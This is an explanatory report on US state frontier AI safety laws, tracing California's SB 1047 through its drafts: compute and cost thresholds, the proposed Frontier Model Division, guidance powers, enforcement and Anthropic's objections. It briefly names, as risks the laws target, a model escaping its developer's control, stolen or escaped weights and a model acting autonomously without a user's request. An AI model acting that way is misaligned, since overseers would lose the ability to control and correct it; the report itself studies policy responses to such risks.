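# State frontier AI safety laws: whom they cover, what they require, and how much discretion they give officials

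## What a frontier AI safety law contains, and where discretion can enter

A frontier AI safety law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to plan for and try to prevent catastrophes that those models could cause or help someone cause. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, and California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

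A general-purpose model, or foundation model, learns from a large and varied body of data and can serve many purposes, such as writing software or answering medical questions. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given moment, so the group keeps changing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how specific AI regulation should be, listed GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the frontier models in mid-2024, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

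These laws address extreme harms, which most current state texts define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The usual routes to such harm are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with little human control, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data fall under other statutes, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Those statutes mostly govern how people use a system rather than how developers build it.

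According to *From Principles to Rules*, the case for legislation assumes that frontier models pose significant risks and that developers will not reduce those risks enough on their own. States acted on these assumptions because Congress had not. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but passed no safety law of its own. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the state bills and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that follow what the large companies already do had become law.

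Each of these laws defines which models and developers it covers and what those developers must do. The bills largely agree on the duties. CSIS found four in all of them: write a safety framework (a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic harm), publish it, assess each model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. Most also require developers to report safety incidents and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

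The remaining part is enforcement, which covers who can act against a developer, when, and with what result. A fine for failing to publish a safety framework punishes a past breach, but it can be imposed before the model has hurt anyone. A law can allow this kind of pre-harm enforcement without going as far as a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing anything.

### Ways to draw the scope

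Most legislators have started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had then reached, and the state laws adopted that figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the measure's appeal. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold excludes small developers.

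Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

A law could instead define the models it covers directly by their capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) points out that a capability test would not become outdated when developers learn to get more capability from less compute. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities reliably until it exists, so the test is of little use for duties that apply during training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law.

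Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer rather than the model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Firms change more slowly than models, and generalist legislators can understand a firm's accounts more easily than its training methods. They concede that this approach could miss developers well behind the frontier, to whom dangerous capabilities may spread. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned against generic measures of company size for a similar reason. The three enacted state laws combine the two approaches. They count a model as frontier above 10^26 operations and place the heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

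### What 10^26 operations cost

Another option is the cost of training, which SB 1047 would have used alongside compute. Training compute is roughly six operations for every parameter and every training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. About two of the six operations produce a prediction, and about four work out how to correct the parameters.

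Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens of text:

- Compute: 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.
- Chip time: at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours.
- Cost: at $2 per chip-hour, about $139 million.

A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish the job in just under four months. This assumes each chip runs at about 40 percent of the theoretical peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

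The cost is proportional to the rental price, which has not moved as people expected. The Technology Express, in *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, put a one-year H100 rental at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, which would raise the cost of the same training run from $118 million to $163 million. SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, attributed the rise to surging demand for AI services. By mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $190 million at the transaction price and $245 million at the advertised rate.

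SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In the example, the law would no longer cover the model once the price fell below $1.44 an hour. Legislators added the cost floor because they expected compute to get cheaper and did not want the law to cover ordinary models. They may still be right in the long run, since newer chips perform more operations per hour and the cost of each operation can fall even while H100 rents rise. For now, a cost test depends on a volatile market and on whose prices are used, and SB 1047 left that calculation to the developer's own reasonable assessment.

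Counting operations also involves choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a statute doesn't address such questions, developers answer them first, subject to the final decision of officials and courts.

### Where officials get to choose

Discretion is the room a law leaves officials to choose whom to regulate, what to require and when to act. It depends largely on how specific the text is. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour leaves little to argue about once the police have a reading, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed leaves much more. *From Principles to Rules* uses this comparison and associates specific rules with limited discretion for regulators, and broad principles with significant discretion. An obligation to publish a safety framework by a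 set date is like the speed limit. An obligation to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm is more like the duty to drive at a reasonable speed, because a court must decide afterwards what a careful developer would have done.

A legislature can also delegate by letting an agency make rules that bind developers much as the statute does. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years, according to Bullock and colleagues. States have their own procedural statutes. Guidance is quicker because it does not bind anyone by itself. But if a statute requires courts to consider whether a developer followed an agency's guidance, developers take a legal risk by ignoring it, and the agency gets part of the effect of a rule with less of the procedure.

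An agency that has the power to define a law's terms can sometimes decide whom the law covers. In an example from Bullock and colleagues, a federal statute provides for efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and federal courts now choose the better reading themselves unless Congress has clearly given the choice to the agency. State courts follow their own rules on deference, so the same vague phrase could give an agency more power in one state than in another.

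Under a typical enforcement clause, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, *may* sue but doesn't have to. One developer can therefore be sued while another with the same defect in its paperwork is not, and courts seldom review a decision not to sue. The threat of a suit can also lead a company to settle before any judge has looked at the claim.

If the case goes ahead, the attorney general has to prove it, and the court chooses among the remedies the law allows. The remedy might be a civil penalty, usually capped by statute, or an injunction, which orders the developer to do something or stop doing it. An order to publish a missing document costs a developer very little, but an order to withdraw its main model could cost far more than any fine, so a law's list of remedies deserves as much attention as its list of duties.

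### Fixed text or delegated power

Legislators who distrust discretion can write everything into the statute. Developers then know in advance whether the law applies to them, and the legislators who decided whom it covers have to answer to voters. A statute is also harder to overturn in court than an agency's rule.

Technical definitions go out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. Bullock and colleagues recount that ordinary commercial machines kept passing the figure, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became useless, and for several years the controls did little. Compute thresholds already have some of the same problem. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by using more compute when someone asks a question. Its smaller version,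 o1-mini, almost certainly used far less than 10^26 operations in training, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

Fixed thresholds can also end up covering too many models. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had counted only three models that it estimated were above 10^26 operations. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will pass that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

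Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction over time. It might be lowered because better methods get more capability from the same compute. It might be raised because experience may show that models just above it are harmless, and because cheaper compute lets smaller firms train models that exceed it. Correcting the threshold therefore takes a judgement about risk. An agency can hire people to make that judgement, and can revise a rule sooner than most legislatures can amend a statute.

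Critics fear this same flexibility. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, favour regular updating but take these objections seriously: sudden changes make it hard for companies to plan, state agencies may lack the necessary expertise, and officials may stretch a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots. An official with a grudge against a company could also misuse the power deliberately.

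Arnold and Bernardo respond by proposing limits on the power. The statute can set a timetable for reviews, require public notice, list the evidence an agency must consider, and state a purpose that confines future changes, for example "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date". People will still disagree about which models are the most advanced, but a court can hold the agency to the stated purpose. An early version of California's SB 53 would have limited discretion further. It let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but only a new statute could have brought them in. Legislators later dropped that clause.

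Laws can delegate very different amounts of power. Letting officials adjust one number, within limits and after public comment, is much less dangerous than letting them decide what counts as a frontier model. Officials still have discretion when a law delegates nothing. If a threshold stays fixed while the number of covered developers grows, an attorney general's office with a small staff has to choose which developers to pursue, and it can do so without publishing a rule or hearing from anyone.

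### Five questions for each law

General arguments about discretion therefore settle little until one looks at a particular text. The same five questions apply to every bill, statute and executive order that follows:

1. **Who can change what is covered?** The answer may be the legislature alone, or an agency that can move a threshold or rewrite a definition.
2. **Who can add to the duties?** This includes guidance, where the statute gives it legal weight.
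3. **How open are the definitions of harm?** A count of deaths leaves less room than a phrase such as "grave harm to public safety", although even a count requires someone to decide whether the model caused them.
4. **When can officials go to court, and for what remedy?** A power to seek fines after a disaster differs greatly from a power to seek a model's withdrawal before one.
5. **What procedure and review bind them?** Public notice, written reasons and a judge's power to overturn the decision all count here, as do the constitutional limits that apply whatever the statute provides.

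## California's SB 1047 as first drafted: a new agency for frontier models

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to take precautions before they began training, and created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to specify those precautions. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Legislators removed the Division from the bill in August 2024, about a month before the governor vetoed it.

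LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists nine drafts between February 7 and July 3. The first was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the ninth was its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In between, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly rewrote much of it. Some objections to the February text do not apply to the July one.

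### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's February draft covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it could reasonably be expected to score about as well as such a model on the standard benchmarks for comparing models. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The draft left it to industry practice and standards bodies, rather than state officials, to determine what counted as similar.

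The words "in 2024" were partly a drafting error, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April hearing. The California Legislature's April 8 draft removed them from the compute test but kept 2024 as the reference year in the performance test. The performance test now covered any model trained with enough compute to match or beat a model that had used more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

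The bill's definition fixed the level of capability and let the compute needed to reach it fall. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. By 2027 a developer could match a 2024 frontier model with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and by 2030 with a sixty-fourth. The bill would have covered both models without anyone issuing a new rule. This addressed the weakness of using a compute threshold alone, which misses small but capable models. It also meant that a law about catastrophes would cover increasingly cheap and ordinary models, and that developers would have to predict benchmark scores before training.

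The California Legislature's June 5 draft dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost floor to the compute threshold. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the compute threshold adjustable again, this time by letting an agency change it. The committee explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the threshold and that, like Heim and Koessler, it thought the figure might later prove too high or too low.

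Under the committee's amendments, the Division would issue regulations every year from 2027 to reset two compute thresholds, one for new models and one for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Until 2027, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would count as the developer of a new covered model. If the Division adopted no regulation, the original thresholds would remain in force. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

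### Harms, exemptions and the shutdown duty

The central concept in the early drafts was a "hazardous capability", the ability of a covered model to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The California Legislature's February draft listed a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage, and $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. It also included "other threats to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

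By July the bill used the term "critical harm" instead, and legislators had narrowed the list. A cyberattack counted only if the model gave precise instructions for it. Harm from information that people could already find elsewhere did not count. The catch-all remained as "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Neither draft specified how many people "mass casualties" meant.

Anthropic (2024), the company that develops the Claude models, asked legislators to delete the catch-all as vague. The catch-all was narrower than its wording alone suggests, because courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. A flood of misleading chatbot answers would be a poor fit beside a nerve-gas attack. But the bill also instructed courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors a broader reading. If a severe harm of a new kind had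 occurred, such as the collapse of a payment system through an error rather than an attack, an attorney general would have had a respectable argument that the catch-all covered it, and the developer would have had little warning.

Under the February draft, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which would exempt it from most of the duties. To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes others might later make to the model. One way to do this was to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities. The developer then certified its grounds to the Division.

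The California Legislature's April 16 draft renamed this a "limited duty exemption". By June 5 the bill let developers choose whether to seek it and required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, still objected. It called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to know whether it was safe, but could not train the model until it knew. The Chamber argued that this would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

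The Chamber was right that few developers could have used the exemption before training, but its conclusion does not follow. A developer without an exemption could still train its model if it took the listed precautions and no unreasonable risk remained, and it could claim the exemption later based on test results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption anyway, partly because it saw no sense in treating models of this size as risky and then exempting some of them. This made the bill stricter for developers, but it also removed a source of official discretion, because under the earlier drafts an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a risk already identified by the Division or by a testing organisation the Division cited.

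Under the California Legislature's July 3 draft, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify each year that the company complied with its safety duties, and the company had to file another certification within 30 days of a model's release. Both certifications were under penalty of perjury, and the Chamber warned of criminal liability. Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have been a crime. But an officer would still have had to swear that the company's safeguards were "reasonable", a legal judgement that a prosecutor might dispute. Anthropic wanted the word "perjury" removed and said it was not essential to the bill's aims.

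The shutdown duty particularly alarmed open-source developers, who release model weights for anyone to download and run. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The February draft defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession "of a person", without specifying which person. Read broadly, this required developers to switch off copies on strangers' machines. The June 5 draft limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, and the committee then narrowed it to training runs, the model itself and the derivatives that the developer controlled. A company could then comply by cutting power to its own hardware, so the objection, though sound in February, no longer applied by July.

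### What the Frontier Model Division would have done

The Division began as part of California's Department of Technology. In June the Assembly committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. By July its tasks were to:

- review developers' annual certifications, and publish summaries of them along with anonymised reports of safety incidents;
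- advise the attorney general on possible violations;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices, including "more specific components of or requirements under" the statutory duties;
- reset the two compute thresholds each year by regulation;
- charge fees to cover its reasonable costs;
- propose model jury instructions for lawsuits over violations;
- describe the kinds of AI event likely to amount to a state of emergency, and what the governor could order in response;
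- appoint committees to advise the governor on emergencies and to write evaluation guidelines for harmless open-source models.

The drafts said that the Division "shall" do all of these things. It could not have refused to write guidance, for instance, though it could decide what the guidance contained. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, nevertheless described a similar list as matters within the agency's "discretion under the statute". The firm also listed "rulemaking for open-source AI", which overstates the power, because the open-source guidelines were voluntary for developers and concerned models that could not cause critical harm.

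Several items matter less than their names suggest. Under the bill's express terms, the emergency guidance would not have changed the governor's existing powers. The jury instructions, which judges read to jurors to explain the law, were only proposals, and the Judicial Council, the policy-making body of California's courts, could reject them. But they gave the Division a second route to influence. The California Legislature's July 3 draft required the proposal to explain how the Division's own regulations should affect a verdict and how jurors should compare a developer's safety framework with those of similar companies.

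The accreditation scheme came closest to licensing. In the spring drafts, the Division would accredit outside organisations to certify that developers followed its standards, and by June 5 the drafters had labelled the scheme optional. The Assembly committee made it compulsory from 2028, so that a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The same committee told critics that the bill created no state-sponsored licensing regime. This was formally true because private auditors would issue the required certificates, but the Division would have chosen the auditors. On July 3, legislators replaced the scheme with a yearly independent audit that did not hold up a release, and left the Division to advise on how auditors should work.

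### From implementing guidance to considering it

An instruction in the February draft gave the Division most of its power. A developer had to "implement all covered guidance" until it could make a positive safety determination. Covered guidance included applicable guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. It also included industry best practices, the standards of private bodies, and practices that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognised.

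The list did not specify what a developer should do when two of these sources disagreed. A company might have had to implement one test procedure from NIST, another from the Division and a third that its competitors used. The February draft also required every safety framework to meet "other criteria" in the Division's guidance. Guidance of this kind is as binding as a regulation. The official who wrote it could have added to a developer's duties, and the attorney general could then have sued to enforce the new duties.

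The June 5 draft narrowed the sources to official guidance and industry practice on managing hazardous capabilities, but developers still had to implement all of it. A separate clause required them to take any other reasonably necessary measures in light of guidance from the Division, NIST and standards bodies.

The Assembly committee replaced all this later in June with a requirement that developers "consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standards bodies. It also deleted the Division's power to set extra criteria for safety frameworks. A developer could read the guidance, record why a different method suited its model better, and use that method.

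This was the largest cut in official discretion between February and July, but the Division still had to write "requirements" that developers needed only to consider. In a lawsuit over whether a safeguard was reasonable, a developer that had departed from the state's written advice would have had to explain why, especially if the attorney general had brought the case on the Division's recommendation. California's Administrative Procedure Act is a partial check, because it treats a standard of general application as a regulation whatever the agency calls it, and requires public notice and comment before the agency can enforce it. The more the Division treated its guidance as binding, the more exposed it would have been to a challenge under the Act.

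### Going to court before any harm

The attorney general, not the Division, would have enforced the bill. Under the February draft, the attorney general "shall commence a civil action" on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. By June 5, "shall" had become "may". The change spared developers from mandatory lawsuits over trivial defects and gave the attorney general the usual discretion over which cases to bring.

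Under the July draft, a court could fine a developer for violations from 2026 onward even if they caused no harm. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the cost floor. A court could have fined a developer simply because it found the developer's safety framework inadequate.

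The February text allowed a court to issue an injunction or order a model's deletion only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. It listed a full shutdown in the next paragraph, among "other relief", without that condition. Both the Senate and the Assembly committees nevertheless told members that the condition applied to shutdown as well as deletion. The June 5 draft supports the reading that a court could order a shutdown without harm or an imminent threat, because its ban on shutting down models that posed no imminent threat covered only violations before 2026.

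The July 3 draft closed the gap by applying the same condition to shutdown and deletion. The model had to have caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or to pose an imminent risk to public safety. But the condition set no minimum for the damage, so a violation combined with a modest property loss would have allowed the attorney general to ask a judge to order a shutdown.

The five questions from the previous section had quite different answers in February and July:

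| Question | February 7 draft | July 3 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | No agency, but the similar-performance test depended on industry practice and standards bodies | The Division, by annual regulation from 2027; only the legislature could change the $100 million floor |
| Who can add to the duties? | The Division, NIST, industry and standards bodies, whose guidance developers had to implement | The Division could write more specific requirements, which developers had to consider |
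| How open are the definitions of harm? | Three listed harms, plus other threats of comparable severity | Three narrower harms, plus other grave harms of comparable severity |
| When can officials go to court, and for what? | The attorney general had to sue on reasonable cause; fines and a shutdown order did not require harm | The attorney general could choose; fines did not require harm, but shutdown and deletion required harm or an imminent threat |
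| What procedure and review bind them? | Court review of lawsuits; no special procedure for the Division | Court review; stated criteria and stakeholder input for the thresholds; supervision by a board |

### Anthropic's objection: "broad yet vague"

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because the bill would have regulated the company, but it accepted that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that frontier developers should have to publish safety frameworks.

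Anthropic objected that the state would be judging developers' safety frameworks before anyone knew what a good one looked like. Its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, and they still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that if they could not foresee how such a document would work, officials with no experience of building frontier models would do worse. Those officials might require useless tests or lock the industry into poor ones.

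Anthropic also argued that the Division's mandate was "broad yet vague" because it had to define standards in a fast-moving technical field with no established practices. The company said the agency would have "very wide latitude" and, depending on its opinions or political agenda, might harm startups and independent developers as well as the large companies.

The charge of vagueness is fair when applied to the power to write guidance. The Division was to issue whatever guidance was "necessary to prevent unreasonable risks", "including, but not limited to" more specific requirements. This wording sets a goal but barely limits how the Division could pursue it. By the time Anthropic wrote, however, developers only had to consider the guidance, as Anthropic acknowledged in its letter. The letter is less precise when it describes the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner as having new powers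 to "define and enforce" standards. Both could sue, the Commissioner only over employment matters, but neither could write the standards.

The warning about startups is harder to dismiss than the bill's supporters acknowledged, because the July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. From 2027, a firm that fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than the Division's threshold would become a developer, with the full set of duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million and that no official could change this, but that was true only of newly trained models.

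The initial figure of 3 × 10^25 operations was far more than a startup could afford, costing about $42 million at the earlier example's rate of $2 per chip-hour. But the committee doubted that the figure made sense. It noted that a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, whereas leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, some 65 million times as many. It expected evidence to emerge on how little fine-tuning can make a safe model unsafe, and it gave the Division power to respond. An agency that followed such evidence faithfully could have brought small firms under the law without any political motive. Anthropic instead proposed a fixed threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

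The committee hoped that the mixed membership of the Board of Frontier Models would keep the Division fair and free of a political agenda. The Board would have had one member each from the open-source community, industry and academia, and two appointed by the legislature's leaders. But the governor would have appointed the first three members, a majority, and could also have appointed an executive officer and dismissed that person at will. The Senate would have had to confirm these appointments. The Board would have brought in outside knowledge, but it was not designed to stop a governor from using the Division against a particular company.

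### Would the Division have expanded its own remit?

A further objection would apply even to a competent and well-meaning agency. Dean Ball, whose work with Ramakrishnan on entity-based regulation appears above, and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that regulators look for things to regulate. The reasoning is roughly that an agency hires people who believe in its mission, and the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent but not for a useful product that never appeared. If frontier models turned out to be safe, the agency would have little to do, and its staff would have a reason to find other problems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected to funding the agency through fees on the companies it oversaw, because a wider remit would then give the agency more companies to charge.

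The Division never operated, so the drafts can show only how far such an agency could have gone, not whether officials really behave this way. The Division's most direct way to grow was to lower the compute threshold for new models, but the $100 million cost floor would have stopped it quickly. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have covered no additional models. Cutting the threshold by much more than a quarter would therefore have had no further effect, though the Division could have raised it without limit. Higher rental prices would have left more room for cuts. At the $2.74 per hour that H100s fetched in October 2026, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations.

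The committee gave another reason for describing the Division's discretion over thresholds as "considerably constrained". The Division's regulations had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. A court could have used those criteria to strike down an arbitrary figure. But the criteria would not have set a minimum level of risk for regulation, because some models always pose the greatest risk, even when that risk is small.

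Fees would have given the Division less incentive to grow than the objection implies. It could collect no more than its reasonable costs, and it could spend the money only after the legislature appropriated it. The limit on fees would have risen with the agency's costs, so it would not have prevented slow growth, but legislators would have had to approve the spending. There would also have been very few companies to charge. Encode Justice stressed in its letter of support that no publicly known model yet met the definition, and Epoch AI later counted only three models above 10^26 operations by May 2026. If a handful of large companies had funded the Division, they could just as easily have gained influence over it.

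The Division could more plausibly have expanded its reach through its guidance, which it had to review every two years and could make longer and more demanding each time without outside approval. The February draft required developers to follow the guidance, so the objection is strong against that text. After June, developers could decline to follow it, at some legal risk.

Legislators had themselves written provisions that went beyond catastrophic harm. The February draft told the Division to monitor the functioning of markets for AI models, but that task was gone by June. In July the bill still required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform price schedules, a requirement Anthropic wanted to delete as unrelated to safety. Orrick (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the July whistleblower protections extended to concerns about any AI model, not only covered models.

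### Deterrence instead of a regulator

Anthropic proposed abolishing the Division and relying on deterrence instead. Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety framework, but the state would not judge its contents. Before any harm occurred, officials could sue only over a missing or unimplemented framework, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. The Government Operations Agency could raise the compute threshold after public notice and comment, but could not lower it.

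Supporters of the bill had answered this before Anthropic wrote. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. A lawsuit cannot undo an engineered epidemic. A company also cannot pay damages greater than its assets and insurance, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. The sponsors also argued that the bill's requirements were modest. In the committee's summary, the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and what the developers already claimed to do.

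If developers were already doing what the bill required, they had little to fear from the duties themselves, and the dispute was about who would decide whether they had done enough. Anthropic's proposal would have had a judge or jury decide this after a catastrophe, rather than an agency writing standards in advance. Jurors could not have rewritten the rules for the whole industry, but they would have had to decide what a competent framework looked like with even less technical knowledge than the Division, and already knowing what damage had occurred.

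## SB 1047 as passed and vetoed: a board, an attorney general and reasonable care

In August 2024 California legislators removed the Frontier Model Division, which earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have created. They gave its main powers to the existing Government Operations Agency, enlarged the board supervising the work, and left enforcement with the attorney general. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Several came from Anthropic's July letter. The amendments stopped requiring company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, dropped the uniform price schedules, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard of safety.

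The Senate, which had passed an earlier version almost unanimously, approved the amended bill 30 to 9 on August 29, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The version he received gave these answers to the five questions:

| Question | Enrolled text, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | The Government Operations Agency could reset the compute thresholds; only the legislature could change the dollar floors |
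| Who can add to the duties? | The agency could write guidance, which developers had to consider, and binding rules for auditors |
| How open are the definitions of harm? | Three listed harms, plus other grave harms of comparable severity |
| When can officials go to court, and for what? | Fines after harm or in the face of imminent risk; an injunction for any violation |
| What procedure and review bind them? | Board approval of regulations and guidance; stated criteria for the thresholds; court review |

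### Duties before training, before release and afterwards

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed its first duties before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft, even by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety framework precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The framework had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, explain how they allowed for later changes such as fine-tuning, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the framework, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and the attorney general could demand the full version.

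Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and try to ensure that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model. The same duties would have applied before the developer used an unreleased model internally for anything other than training or evaluation, such as work on its commercial software.

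The strictest clause banned using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer judged that risk first and did not need an official's approval to release the model, so this was not a licensing system. The attorney general could dispute the developer's judgement in court.

Every year the developer had to review its safeguards and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Safety incidents included stolen or escaped model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm, and a model "autonomously engaging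 in behavior other than at the request of a user".

The description of autonomous behaviour would fit much of what AI agents do, since they routinely take steps nobody specifically requested. But an event would have counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have been the first to judge this, usually within three days and with incomplete facts.

### The catch-all stayed in

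Legislators kept most of the July definition of critical harm, including the clause on "other grave harms" that Anthropic had asked them to delete. They also kept the instruction to construe the act liberally, and still did not specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties".

The amendments clarified the developer's causal role. A harm counted only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. If someone combined the model with other software, the model had to contribute materially to the software's ability to do damage. Another amendment broadened the bill slightly. The exemption for publicly available information now applied only to what "an ordinary person" could reasonably find. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon. Every paper might be public, but an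 ordinary person could not have found and combined them.

The catch-all would have been easier to stretch to lesser harms before a disaster than after one, when a court could count the deaths and measure the losses. The ban on release depended on estimates of how likely and how severe a future harm would be. Critics imagined a governor invoking the clause against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over a misleading political image. Under the enrolled text, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the harm was as severe as the listed ones, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

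### An agency, a board and the auditors

The Government Operations Agency would have taken over three of the Division's tasks: updating the compute thresholds, writing safety guidance and regulating auditors. As before, the guidance could have made the statutory duties more specific, but developers would only have had to consider it, along with industry best practices and the advice of other standards bodies. It would have had to be consistent with guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, and from the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. This would have limited what Californian officials could write and given federal officials some influence over it.

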